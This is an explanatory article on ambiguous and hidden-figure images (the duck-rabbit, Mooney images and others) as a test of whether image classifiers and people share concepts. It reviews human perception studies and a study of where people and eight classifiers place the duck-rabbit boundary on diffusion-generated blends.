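# Ambiguous and hidden-figure images as a test of whether vision models and people share concepts

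## Ambiguous figures, hidden figures and what sharing a concept would mean

An ambiguous figure is an image that supports two or more incompatible readings. The best known is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a single head that viewers can see as a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right. A hidden figure is hard to notice because its outline or texture merges with something else in the image. Psychologists have used both since the nineteenth century to study how much of seeing comes from the eye and how much from the viewer's knowledge and expectations. More recently, computer vision researchers have begun to test neural networks on the same kinds of images. They want to know whether a network that can label photographs of ducks about as well as a person does has anything like the person's concept of a duck.

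### The duck-rabbit and seeing-as

The earliest known version of the rabbit-duck drawing appeared, unsigned, in the German humour magazine Fliegende Blätter on 23 October 1892, under the question "Which animals are most like each other?" MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion* dates an American version, in Harper's Weekly, to 19 November 1892. The psychologist Joseph Jastrow introduced the drawing to psychology in 1899 with "The Mind's Eye", an essay in Popular Science Monthly. He described the rabbit as facing right, with a pair of ears behind its face, and the duck as facing left, with the ears now forming its bill. The drawing comes late in a long series of reversible pictures (an open book, a flight of steps, a pile of blocks), from which Jastrow concluded that the viewer's mind settles what the lines on the page leave open. Kihlstrom et al. (2018) trace the oldest of these pictures, Necker's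 cube, to 1832. It is a wire cube whose front and back faces seem to trade places.

Ludwig Wittgenstein took the figure from a book by Jastrow and used it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to separate two uses of the word "see". In the first, a viewer who is asked "What do you see there?" answers with a description or a drawing. In the second, a viewer reports seeing a likeness between two faces, which somebody else might draw accurately without noticing the likeness. Wittgenstein called this second kind of seeing "noticing an aspect", and it is now usually called seeing-as.

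Someone who has only ever seen a rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing will call it a rabbit. They have no reason to say "I am seeing it as a rabbit", just as a diner has no reason to say "now I am seeing this as a fork", because the phrase makes sense only once the viewer knows another way to see the picture. When viewers switch from one reading to the other, they describe the object as if it had changed, yet an exact copy made before the switch would match one made after it. A copy therefore cannot reveal which reading a viewer has. For the ambiguous cube, Wittgenstein's remedy was to have the viewer build or point to a model of what they see, in addition to copying it. A forced choice between "duck" and "rabbit" serves much the same purpose.

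He also imagined an "aspect-blind" person who, shown a design containing both a black cross and a white cross, could pick out either on request but would never experience one giving way to the other. A vision model that correctly names both animals in the duck-rabbit has done only what this person can do. We cannot tell from its answers whether anything in the network resembles the switch from one figure to the other.

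### Four kinds of image

Reversals like the duck-rabbit's are the most studied examples of seeing-as, but the philosopher Dinishak, in *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, thinks it is misleading to model all other examples on them. The differences between examples also matter for testing, because they determine what counts as a right answer.

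In the duck-rabbit, the same region can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The outline stays the same and the head stands out from the blank page under either reading, but the role of every part changes with the animal. Not every answer is acceptable, however. As Dinishak notes, someone who claimed to see a skunk would need to explain plausibly which parts of the drawing correspond to which parts of the skunk.

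The Rubin vase, which the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin published around 1915, works by figure-ground reversal. Viewers see either a white vase or two black profiles facing each other. The border gives a shape to whichever side the viewer takes as the figure, and the other side becomes formless background, so the two readings occupy different parts of the picture. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between the vase and the Necker cube, whose ambiguity depends on low-level visual cues, and the duck-rabbit, which is ambiguous in its meaning.

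Puzzle pictures hide a figure in a scene. Jastrow's readers would have known the kind with a face or an animal among the trees, and he added another example, a lion's head that appears in the head of Liberty on the American silver dollar when the coin is upside down. A later and more famous picture looks like a mass of black splotches until the viewer sees a sniffing Dalmatian. Dinishak stresses that the viewer goes from seeing no organised figure to seeing one, whereas in the duck-rabbit one figure replaces another.

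A moth on tree bark is a more ordinary hidden figure. Camouflage conceals an animal or object through its resemblance to its surroundings, and no artist has to arrange it. If the image is a photograph, a researcher can trace the animal's outline and score answers against it because the animal was really there, but can't check answers about a duck-rabbit this way.

Gestalt psychologists in early twentieth-century Germany described several regularities in how viewers assemble parts into figures. Viewers group elements that lie close together (proximity) or look alike, for instance in colour, size or orientation (similarity). They also treat an outline with gaps as a complete shape (closure). Jastrow had already observed something like closure when he asked a class of more than thirty students to copy letters with some of their contours missing, and all but three or four drew in lines that were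 not there.

These grouping principles explain much of why some figures hide well. When a moth's wings match the bark, for example, viewers group the wings with the tree because they look similar. The principles explain much less about the duck-rabbit, because both readings group the lines in the same way. A vision model could therefore match people on one kind of picture and fail on the other, and the two results would reflect different abilities.

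### How the models arrive at an answer

An image classifier is a network that assigns an image a probability for each label in a fixed list. Its input is a grid of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities:

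p(duck) = exp(z_duck) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all the labels.

If "duck" scores 2, "rabbit" scores 1 and everything else scores far lower, the classifier gives duck a probability of about 0.73 and rabbit about 0.27. To train the network, researchers run labelled photographs through it and gradually adjust the weights to make the correct label more probable. Many classifiers in this field were trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 labels.

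A standard classifier's probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of "duck" can rise only if the probabilities of other labels fall. An even split between "duck" and "rabbit" might mean that the network has detected strong evidence for both animals or little for either. The classifier also returns the same probabilities every time it processes the same picture, so its output has no equivalent of the way a person's perception alternates between duck and rabbit over half a minute of looking.

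CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images without a fixed list of labels. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers that gives its position in a shared space. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million captioned images to place matching images and captions close together and mismatched ones far apart. To classify a picture, a user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a duck" and "a photo of a rabbit" and checks which is closest to the image.

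A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In a common design, an image network (often one trained in CLIP's manner) cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes the converted patches with the user's question and produces its answer one piece of a word at a time. Such a model can reply "both" or explain its answer, which no classifier can do. But its answer draws on what it learned from text as well as on the picture, and people have written a great deal about the duck-rabbit. A model that replies "this is the duck-rabbit illusion" may have recognised a famous drawing, as it would recognise the Mona Lisa.

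Wittgenstein discussed the human version of that reply, "It's a duck-rabbit." He counted it as a plain report of what is on the page, like "It's a rabbit" from someone who has never noticed the duck. In his view, only "Now it's a rabbit" expresses a change of aspect.

### Three senses of sharing a concept

For these tests, a concept can be defined loosely as whatever lets a person or a network treat many different things as one kind. Saying that a person and a model share the concept "duck" could then mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

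In the weakest sense, people and models share a concept if they give the same answers. Hu and colleagues test this by showing both the same generated pictures, which change in steps from a duck to a rabbit, and comparing the responses. They use "perceptual alignment" to mean how closely people's judgments match a machine's on the same picture. Even this comparison takes some care, because a person picks one of two words and a classifier returns a thousand probabilities, so the researcher has to convert one into the other.

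A stronger claim is that people and models rely on the same evidence in the image. Suppose a person recognises ducks by the bill and a network recognises them mainly by the water around them. The two will agree about almost every photograph taken at a pond. To reveal the difference, a researcher can cover or alter the bill, or move the duck onto a lawn, and see whose answer changes. Another method is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels or regions that most affected the model's output. Saliency maps may not distinguish the two readings of the duck-rabbit, however. Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025), who built a collection of merged-animal pictures, observe in *Do you see what I see?* that the same pixels support both "duck" and "rabbit", so the highlighted regions could be identical. The readings differ in the role each part plays, and a test of evidence for this figure has to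 identify that role, perhaps by asking which way the animal faces or by redrawing one part so that it fits only the bill.

The strongest claim is that a model and people have corresponding internal representations. No one expects each unit in a network to match a neuron, so researchers usually compare relations between pictures. They collect human judgments of how similar many pairs of pictures are, or record brain activity while people look at them, and compare the results with the distances between the same pictures in the network's internal activity. If ducks are near geese and far from teapots in both, the two structures correspond to that extent. A network could rely on the bill to recognise ducks, as people do, and still fail this test because it represents ducks as similar to objects with spouts. Answers alone therefore cannot show whether representations correspond. Hu and colleagues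 acknowledge that the differences they find in behaviour may reflect differences in representation, but that their experiments do not measure the geometry of those representations directly.

There is a philosophical objection to inferring concepts from readings of an image at all. In *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, Baz argues against the many interpreters who identify aspects with concepts. A concept is general and can be separated from any particular thing it applies to, whereas the aspect that dawns on someone looking at a drawing is bound up with that drawing. If Baz is right, a match on the duck-rabbit shows at most that two viewers apply the words "duck" and "rabbit" in the same way to one odd picture. Because concepts are general, evidence that two viewers share one has to come from many pictures, which is a good practical reason to use large sets of images whether or not one accepts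 the philosophical argument.

### Why ordinary photographs are a weak test

In a typical photograph of a duck, the bill, the feathers, the posture and the pond all indicate the same label. A viewer can use any of these cues to label the photograph correctly, so agreement between viewers reveals little about which cues they used. If a person and a model each label 95 per cent of a set of photographs correctly, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, even if they use entirely different cues.

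Researchers who compare models have met the same difficulty. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), fifty randomly chosen images of handwritten digits produced little or no disagreement among the candidate models, so human answers gave almost no reason to favour one model over another. The study therefore synthesised images on which two models disagree, so that any human answer counts against at least one of them. Handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs, but the same reasoning applies to any set of images that nearly every competent viewer gets right.

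In an ambiguous figure such as the duck-rabbit, both answers are correct, so correctness can't explain why two viewers prefer the same one. The explanation may still be shallow. Two viewers who choose by coin toss will agree half the time, and a model may have seen the classic drawing and its caption in training. A single famous picture is therefore a very weak test. New images that shift gradually from one animal to the other are a better test because they show where each viewer's answer changes, which a model could not have learned from captions on the web.

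## How people resolve ambiguous and hidden figures

People interpret the same ambiguous drawing differently depending on its tilt, where they look and the time of year. Researchers comparing a model with people therefore have to decide which viewing conditions to use as the human standard.

### One reading at a time

Someone who keeps looking at an ambiguous figure usually reports one reading, then the other, then the first again. Each reading of the Necker cube lasts a few seconds before the other replaces it, according to *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements*. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to report only one reading at a time "exclusivity". Knowing that a drawing contains two animals does not remove this tendency.

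Researchers usually track the alternation by having viewers press a key when the picture seems to change. *Novel method* warns that these reports also depend on how viewers monitor themselves and how sure they want to be before they press. Two people could therefore have the same experience and produce different records.

People may be limited to one reading at a time only when they look at a single drawing. Technology Networks' *Decoding Ambiguity* uses a pair of images from the University of Alberta to illustrate the question of whether a viewer shown two copies of the duck-rabbit side by side sees two ducks, two rabbits or one of each. Jensen and Mathewson reported in 2011 that people can see both readings at once in paired figures. A model that answers "a duck and a rabbit" when shown two copies is therefore reporting something people can also see, though people do not usually give that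 answer for a single copy.

### Where viewers look

Hsu and Chen (2025), in *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, tracked people's eyes while they looked at the duck-rabbit and the Necker cube and reported each reversal. Viewers fixated different regions depending on which interpretation they saw, and their gaze moved from one region to another before a reversal. On the duck-rabbit, they tended to fixate near the rabbit's mouth when they saw a rabbit and near the beak, on the opposite side of the head, when they saw a duck.

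Hsu and Chen suspected that "inhibition of return" might contribute to reversals. After attention has stayed in one place for a while, it tends to move elsewhere and is slow to come back. If attending to each side of the head favours a different animal, this tendency alone could make the readings alternate. In a further experiment, they masked the region the viewer was attending to, so that it no longer stood out. Viewers then shifted their gaze between regions more often and reported more reversals.

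It is still hard to tell whether the eye movement or the new reading comes first. In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) had 16 people view several ambiguous figures freely and report the dominant reading by pressing buttons. For the duck-rabbit, gaze positions began to differ about 270 milliseconds before the reported reversal. But pressing a button takes a few tenths of a second, so the reading may have changed before the eyes moved.

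Wolf and colleagues therefore tested whether where people look affects which reading they see. They had 24 people fixate one of two chosen spots and then showed each figure for about 0.3 seconds, five times per spot. Across four illusions, people tended to report the reading associated with the spot, with an average effect of 0.84 standard deviations. For the duck-rabbit alone, the effect was 0.45, and the data were less than twice as likely if gaze mattered as if it did not. A figure that can be seen as a seal or a donkey showed no significant effect. Gaze evidently can influence which reading people see in some figures, but the causal evidence for the duck-rabbit is weak.

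The same 24 people also viewed images that blended a face with a house in nine proportions, and said which of the two looked stronger. From their answers Wolf and colleagues calculated each person's point of subjective equality (PSE), the point on a scale between two readings at which an observer chooses each half the time. The PSE averaged 43 per cent face when people looked between the eyes and 49 per cent when they looked at a prominent part of the house, so fixation alone shifted it by six percentage points. This matters when researchers compare human and classifier boundaries on generated duck-rabbits, because a standard classifier takes in the whole picture at once and has no point of fixation.

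### Rotation, season and wording

Rotating an ambiguous figure changes the picture itself, but only slightly. In *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016) briefly showed observers 17 rotations of an ambiguous figure and asked for a quick response. The probability of each answer changed gradually with orientation, with no single angle at which everyone switched. The researchers concluded that observers were judging how close each rotation came to a typical example of a category. When the figure was hard to classify, differences between observers and contexts could predict the answers better than the figure's physical properties did.

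The best-known effect of context is seasonal. In 1993 Brugger and Brugger reported that people shown the duck-rabbit on Easter Sunday named a rabbit more often than people shown it in October. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* describes how hearing a young woman's voice beforehand can help viewers switch between interpretations of the drawing that can be seen as a young woman or an old one.

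Easter may make people see a rabbit, make them more willing to say "rabbit", or lead them to look at a different part of the drawing. Wolf and colleagues found that answers can shift while perception apparently stays the same. They asked 20 people which of two dots moved faster, and paid ten cents for one correct answer and one cent for the other. People's answers shifted towards the better-paid option, but the speed at which their eyes followed the dots, which normally agrees closely with perceived speed, did not. Judging dots for money differs from interpreting a drawing at Easter, so the result gives only some reason for caution. When the researchers asked people to see a particular animal in the duck-rabbit, without mentioning eye movements, people's gaze positions for the two animals differed by 4.6 degrees of visual angle, about a quarter of the drawing's width.

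Takatsuki and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Intaitė and colleagues as evidence that visual and contextual cues have partly independent effects on what people report, and that these effects roughly add. For example, if tilting the image slightly and mentioning Easter each raised the share of "rabbit" answers by ten percentage points, doing both would raise it by about twenty.

Simple addition of percentages must fail near the extremes, because nobody can answer "rabbit" more than 100 per cent of the time. One way around this is to add the effects on the log-odds scale instead:

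log-odds of "rabbit" = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of answering "rabbit".

A cue that adds 1 on this scale raises p from 50 to 73 per cent, but if p is already 95 per cent, the same cue raises it only to 98. Additive cues would therefore change p most for the most ambiguous pictures, which fits what Moreno Sánchez and colleagues observed about context. A model and a person could also respond equally strongly to a cue on this scale but show very different percentage changes, if one of them was nearly certain beforehand.

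### Does the direction go with the animal?

Because the duck and the rabbit face opposite ways, viewers may settle the direction and the animal together. If so, changing the direction they expect should change the animal they report. Hsu and Chen tested this with the inward bias, a tendency to see a figure near the edge of a frame as facing into the frame. The bias significantly affected which animal people reported first, and the effect faded as they kept looking.

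Conversely, there is evidence that how people interpret a figure influences which way they see it move. In *Perceptual Bias for Forward-Facing Motion*, researchers shifted a partly covered row of shapes sideways so that they could appear to move left or right. Viewers tended to see the shapes move in the direction they appeared to face. The bias was usually largest for triangles, smaller for mice and absent for the letter R. With the duck-rabbit, it was consistent with the direction viewers thought the figure was facing.

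In a third experiment, from *The role of semantics in the perceptual organization of shape*, participants saw pairs of ambiguous outlines with a different animal name under each, and matched points on one outline to points on the other. For instance, they matched points on the swan's head to points on the squirrel's head. Participants evidently used the names to decide which part of the outline was the head, and the head's position largely determines which way an animal faces. However, the task did not measure perceived direction.

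There is little direct evidence from people for a link between which animal they see in an ambiguous figure and which way they see it facing. The duck-rabbit is poorly suited to testing this link because each animal faces only one way in the drawing, so a viewer who reports "duck" has in effect also reported "left". A better test would use new figures in which either animal could face either way, and would ask viewers separately which animal they see and which way it faces.

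### Two-tone images and the source photograph

Some pictures have a second reading that viewers do not find without help. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* describes an image that looks like a parrot but is also a woman in body paint. Viewers have to reorganise the whole scene before they can see the woman, and the two readings compete only after that. A hidden figure such as the sniffing Dalmatian differs because viewers have no initial reading to start from.

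Psychologists often study hidden figures with Mooney images, which contain only pure black and pure white. They are named after Mooney, who coloured them by hand in the 1950s. Researchers now usually start with a greyscale photograph, blur it to remove fine detail, and choose a brightness threshold. Pixels above the threshold become white and the rest become black. The result keeps some edges from the photograph but does not show what caused them, so a boundary between black and white might be the outline of a dog or the edge of its shadow.

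Reining and Wallis (2024), in *A psychophysical evaluation of techniques for Mooney image generation*, compared four automatic ways of choosing the threshold that divides a blurred photograph into black and white. People identified the resulting images about equally well, but the amount of blur needed more careful tuning. They note that for most purposes, the ideal Mooney image looks like meaningless patches until the viewer sees the source photograph, and like a coherent object afterwards. Because the image stays the same, any change in what viewers report seeing must come from the viewers.

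Seeing the matching photograph can greatly increase how often people report recognising a Mooney image. In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, researchers showed 18 people 33 Mooney images repeatedly, before and after the matching photographs, and asked whether they recognised each image. They counted an image as recognised if the person said yes on at least four presentations. On average, people recognised 34.0 per cent of the images before seeing the photographs and 87.4 per cent afterwards. The photograph rarely came immediately before its Mooney image, so a brief carry-over between pictures cannot explain the improvement. As a control, the researchers also used catch images, which they paired with photographs that did not match. However, people only had to say that they recognised an image, which is easier than naming it correctly.

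Baseline recognition depends heavily on which images are chosen, so the figure of 34 per cent is not a general human score. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, people identified Mooney images without seeing any photograph, with a mean accuracy of 56 per cent and a mean response time of 6.23 seconds. The researchers had used pilot studies to select images that at least 30 per cent of people could solve. A model tested on one set of images cannot sensibly be compared with people tested on another.

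### The MooneyMaker experiment

Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *MooneyMaker*, tried to make the choice of images less arbitrary with a software package that generates them automatically. Some of its methods choose the blur and threshold that keep the edges of the Mooney image as close as possible to those of the photograph, and others try to disrupt the edges. Both kinds use the same measure of difference:

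L(T, M) = ½ [d(T, M) + d(M, T)]

T is the set of edge pixels in the photograph, and M is the set in the Mooney image. The term d(T, M) is the average distance from each edge pixel in T to the nearest one in M, and d(M, T) is the same average measured from M to T. L is therefore low only when the Mooney image keeps the original edges and adds few false ones. Maximising L on its own would favour images that are nearly all black or all white, so the disruption methods penalise unequal amounts of black and white.

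The team tested five methods of making Mooney images on 54 photographs, 18 each of objects, natural scenes and faces, producing 270 images. Each of 30 students saw one Mooney version of each photograph for 1.5 seconds, typed a word or two describing it, and rated the difficulty. The students then watched each Mooney image fade into its photograph and back, twice, before repeating the task in a new order.

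A language model tidied the typed answers, with researchers reviewing its work, and a second program scored how close each answer was in meaning to the correct label. For a picture of a waterfall, "plants" scored 0.35, "river" 0.57 and "waterfall" 1. Because close answers get partial credit, a student's score could improve without the student finding the right object.

People scored higher after seeing the photographs for all five methods. Preserving the edges did not make the images significantly easier at first than a simple method with fixed blur and the average brightness as its threshold. Disrupting the edges made the images significantly harder, and the gains were larger because the initial scores were so low. The abstract describes the larger gains as higher recognition after the photograph, which could mislead, because people still scored lower on the edge-disrupted images after seeing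 the photographs than they had on the others before seeing any.

No control group saw the Mooney images twice without the photographs, so repetition may account for some of the improvement. Reining and colleagues considered 1.5 seconds long enough to interpret an image if the viewer could interpret it at all, but people in the insight experiment took more than six seconds on average. The students might have solved some of the pictures they missed at first if they had been given more time.

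In four experiments with 51, 60, 61 and 59 students, Solomons and Berry (2026) found that people correctly named the components of Mooney images more often if they had previously been exposed to them. This happened both when viewing time was fixed and when viewers set their own pace. Two people with different earlier exposure could therefore name different things in the same picture. Solomons and Berry caution that some participants may have deliberately remembered the earlier material, so a correct name would not prove that they saw the picture differently.

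### When the photograph contradicts the first guess

A team led by Linde-Domingo at the University of Granada's Mind, Brain and Behavior Research Center (CIMCYC) studied how expectations affect what people see in Mooney images, using more than 1,800 images and over 100,000 responses from nearly 1,000 people. CIMCYC's *How Does the Brain Resolve Ambiguous Images?* (2026) reports that people first use prior knowledge to guess at the object, and that after they have seen the original photograph, their perception depends more on a precise match between the image and what they now know.

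New information improved perception most when it strongly confirmed or strongly contradicted what the viewer had expected, and less in between (a U-shaped relationship). For example, if a viewer takes a set of black patches for a dog, a photograph of a dog or a teapot should help them more than a photograph of something only moderately unlike a dog. A wrong first guess is therefore not always an obstacle, and an experiment that records only whether first guesses were right or wrong would miss how far off the wrong ones were.

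## Where people and image classifiers place the boundary between duck and rabbit

Hu and colleagues made their series of pictures with an image generator, then compared where people and eight image classifiers switched from answering "duck" to answering "rabbit". They first published the study in 2026 as *A Framework for Generating Semantically Ambiguous Images*, and on 30 October released a revision with a new title, an extra control and recalculated results. In both versions, the classifiers switch to "rabbit" earlier in the series than people do, but the versions differ on how abruptly each group switches.

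### Mixing two prompts

The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up a little at a time, here over 60 steps. A text embedding, the set of numbers that CLIP's text network produces from a prompt, steers each step. Hu and colleagues took the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed them in a ratio α:

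emb(α) = (1 − α) × emb(duck) + α × emb(rabbit)

If a number in the duck prompt's embedding is 2 and the corresponding number in the rabbit prompt's embedding is 4, a mixing ratio of α = 0.3 gives 2.6. The generator receives the plain duck prompt at α = 0 and the plain rabbit prompt at α = 1. At values in between, it receives an embedding that no typed prompt could produce.

They also varied the guidance scale g, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then combines the two:

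estimate = without + g × (with − without)

At a guidance scale of g = 1, only the prompted estimate counts, and larger values exaggerate what the prompt adds. Hu and colleagues used six guidance scales from 2.5 to 15 and five mixing ratios from 0.3 to 0.7, after pilot tests showed that they did not need more extreme ratios. They generated 300 pictures, using ten random starting points (seeds) for each combination. Each picture blends the two animals in a single upright view, whereas the 50 duck-rabbits that Takatsuki and colleagues generated for vision-language models change from one animal to the other when rotated by 90 degrees.

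### A choice for people and a simulated choice for classifiers

Twenty people from a university took the duck-rabbit test, and another 20 took the same kind of test with pictures that ranged from elephant to rabbit. Hu and colleagues dropped one person from the first group for unrealistic response patterns, leaving 19. Each picture appeared for half a second before the person chose between two words. Everyone saw all 300 pictures once in random order, so each person gave 50 answers at every guidance scale, ten for each mixing ratio.

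Nineteen people is a small sample, but the method fits a separate curve to each person from many answers, so it depends less on the number of participants than a survey would. A bigger concern is that people used their own devices, including phones, and could look anywhere in the picture. Wolf and colleagues found that fixation alone can shift such a boundary, so the human result here is specific to these loosely controlled viewing conditions.

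To convert the classifiers' probabilities into choices, Hu and colleagues picked two ImageNet labels for duck (drake and red-breasted merganser) and three for rabbit (wood rabbit, hare and Angora). They averaged the probabilities within each animal and ignored the other 995 labels:

P(rabbit) = average rabbit probability / (average rabbit probability + average duck probability)

Suppose a classifier gives the duck labels 0.30 and 0.02, and the rabbit labels 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06. The averages are 0.16 and 0.12, so P(rabbit) is 0.12 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 0.43. A program then drew "rabbit" with the probability calculated this way. Hu and colleagues could compare the proportion of "rabbit" draws across the ten seeds with a person's proportion of "rabbit" answers. For the elephant test, the revision simulates 20 participants from each classifier to match the 20 people.

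### Reading the curve

As α rises, the share of "rabbit" answers climbs from near zero to near one along an S-shaped curve. Psychologists call this a psychometric function. Hu and colleagues fitted the logistic version:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(α − PSE)))

Here the PSE is the mixing ratio at which the two answers are equally likely, and b sets how steeply the curve rises there. They then defined

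Bias = PSE − 0.5

A negative bias means that the observer switches to "rabbit" before the mixture reaches halfway. When b = 20 and a picture has α = 0.5, an observer whose PSE is 0.5 answers "rabbit" half the time. If the PSE is 0.4, the exponent becomes −20 × 0.1 = −2, and P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88. A small shift in the boundary along the α scale can therefore change many of the answers to pictures near the middle.

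Sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the PSE, which is b/4 for this function. When b = 20, the sensitivity is 5, so near the boundary each extra 0.01 of rabbit in the mixture adds about five percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers. Bias and sensitivity can vary independently, so two observers may switch at the same place, one gradually and the other almost at once.

### Classifiers switch to "rabbit" sooner

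In the first version of the study, people's average bias on the duck-rabbit pictures was −0.015, very close to halfway. Averaging the published figures for the eight classifiers gives about −0.08.

| Guidance scale | People | Average of eight classifiers | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| 5.0 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 7.5 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
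| 12.5 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 15.0 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

With these biases and the average sensitivities, the curve predicts that a typical person would call an evenly mixed picture a rabbit about 59 per cent of the time, and a typical classifier would do so about 91 per cent of the time.

The classifiers' average bias halved between the lowest guidance scale and the highest. Part of this drop came from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network from 2012, which had one of the strongest biases towards rabbit at the lowest scale and none at the highest, about the same as people. Apart from AlexNet, the design of the network made little difference. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, put the boundary in much the same place as a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole picture. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the brain's visual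 system, had the largest average bias of the eight. All eight learned from ImageNet labels, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the training data and objective may matter more than the architecture.

When an elephant replaces the duck, the gap between people and classifiers shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size, but most classifiers still differ from people in the same direction. In the revision, people's biases on the elephant-rabbit pictures range from −0.019 to 0.026 and average almost exactly zero, while the eight classifiers average about −0.02. Seven of the classifiers lean towards rabbit at every guidance scale from 5 upwards. AlexNet is again the exception, leaning towards elephant at all six guidance scales. However, its 95 per cent interval includes zero at two of them, and the curve fits its answers poorly at the highest scale.

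In the revision, Hu and colleagues tested whether the classifiers were simply bad at recognising generated animals, using 120 pictures made from the unmixed prompts. Seven classifiers named all 120 correctly and AlexNet missed one rabbit, which rules out a general failure to tell the animals apart. The check cannot explain the shift in the middle, because an observer who switches at 0.42 and one who switches at 0.5 will both get every unmixed picture right.

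### How abrupt the switch is

The first version also concluded that classifiers have sharper boundaries than people and that the guidance scale affects people's sensitivity more than the classifiers'. Human sensitivity on the duck-rabbit pictures rose from 3.94 at guidance scale 2.5 to 6.20 at 5 and then levelled off. The classifiers' sensitivity stayed between 5.70 and 7.62 throughout.

However, 21 of the 48 classifier estimates in that version are 7.61 or 7.62, which looks like a ceiling in the fitting procedure. With one simulated answer for each of ten pictures, a classifier may answer "duck" every time at one mixing ratio and "rabbit" every time at the next. Any sufficiently steep curve fits such data, so the slope depends on the fitting software's settings. If many classifiers were already at the ceiling, a higher guidance scale could not have raised their estimated sensitivity.

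The revised figures for elephant and rabbit no longer cluster at one value, and they suggest a different effect of guidance. The classifiers' average sensitivity rises from 4.9 at the lowest guidance scale to a peak of 8.3 at a scale of 10, then drops to 6.3 at 15. People's sensitivity also peaks at 10, going from 4.6 to 7.0 to 6.6 across the same scales. For this pair, guidance affects classifiers at least as much as it affects people.

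The ranking is also unstable. At a guidance scale of 10, people switch more abruptly than every classifier in the first version and less abruptly than every classifier in the revision. At 15, five of the eight classifiers are less sensitive than people. The intervals in the revision don't show which differences are real, because five of the six human sensitivity estimates fall outside their own 95 per cent intervals. This suggests that the estimates and the intervals summarise different quantities. The difference in bias is much better supported than the difference in sensitivity.

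### Halfway according to CLIP

Because people switch near α = 0.5 and most classifiers switch earlier, Hu and colleagues suggest that human perception may be closer to CLIP's arrangement of concepts than the classifiers are. This inference needs care because there is no natural midpoint between a duck and a rabbit. The value 0.5 is the midpoint of a straight line between two lists of numbers produced by a text network. A different network, or the same one given "a mallard" instead of "a duck", would produce a different line.

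Even with the same prompts, pictures generated along a straight line between two text embeddings can change at an uneven pace. *ELROND* (2026) tracked 700 transitions between concepts in a diffusion model's pictures and measured them with CLIP's image network. Straight lines in the text embedding became strongly curved paths in CLIP's picture space, so equal steps in the text embedding produced unequal steps in the pictures. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) asked people to rank blended pictures and found that interpolating between prompt embeddings did less well than other methods. It also notes that a point between two embeddings may not correspond to a meaningful blend.

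Mixing the embeddings of two nouns does often produce pictures that show both concepts. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mixed the embeddings of 1,000 random pairs of nouns in a closely related version of Stable Diffusion and made ten pictures from each. They counted a pair as blended if CLIP detected both concepts in at least two of the ten pictures. When the embeddings were mixed equally, 62 per cent of pairs passed. Some of these pairs produced two separate things in one scene, as when "calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, while others produced a single hybrid, as when "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider. With a duck and a rabbit, one seed might give a furry duck and another a duck's head on a rabbit's body. Neither is much like Jastrow's drawing, where every line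 belongs to both animals.

This doesn't undermine the comparison between people and classifiers, because both saw the same pictures. Replacing α with any other scale that rises from duck to rabbit would change the size of each bias but not the order in which the observers switch. But the description of people as nearly unbiased does depend on CLIP. The further claim that people agree with CLIP would be better supported if CLIP's image network had also judged the 300 pictures, but it was not among the eight classifiers.

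### From label probabilities to answers

ImageNet has three rabbit labels and two duck labels, which might seem to explain the lean towards rabbit. This imbalance would give rabbit an advantage if the probabilities for each animal were added up, as they were in an earlier comparison of people and networks, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). In the example above, the duck labels have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 and the rabbit labels 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06. Adding instead of averaging raises P(rabbit) from 0.43 to 0.36 / 0.68 = 0.53, which changes the result from duck to rabbit for the same classifier output.

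Hu and colleagues averaged the labels' probabilities, which removes this advantage, so the rabbit bias appears despite their method. The choice between adding and averaging also affects the boundary less than the example implies. Adding multiplies the odds of "rabbit" by 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. With the classifiers' average sensitivity of 7.2, b is about 29, so the PSE would move by 0.41 / 29 = 0.014, far less than the observed 0.08. The elephant test supports the same conclusion, because they also used two labels for the elephant and the bias was much smaller.

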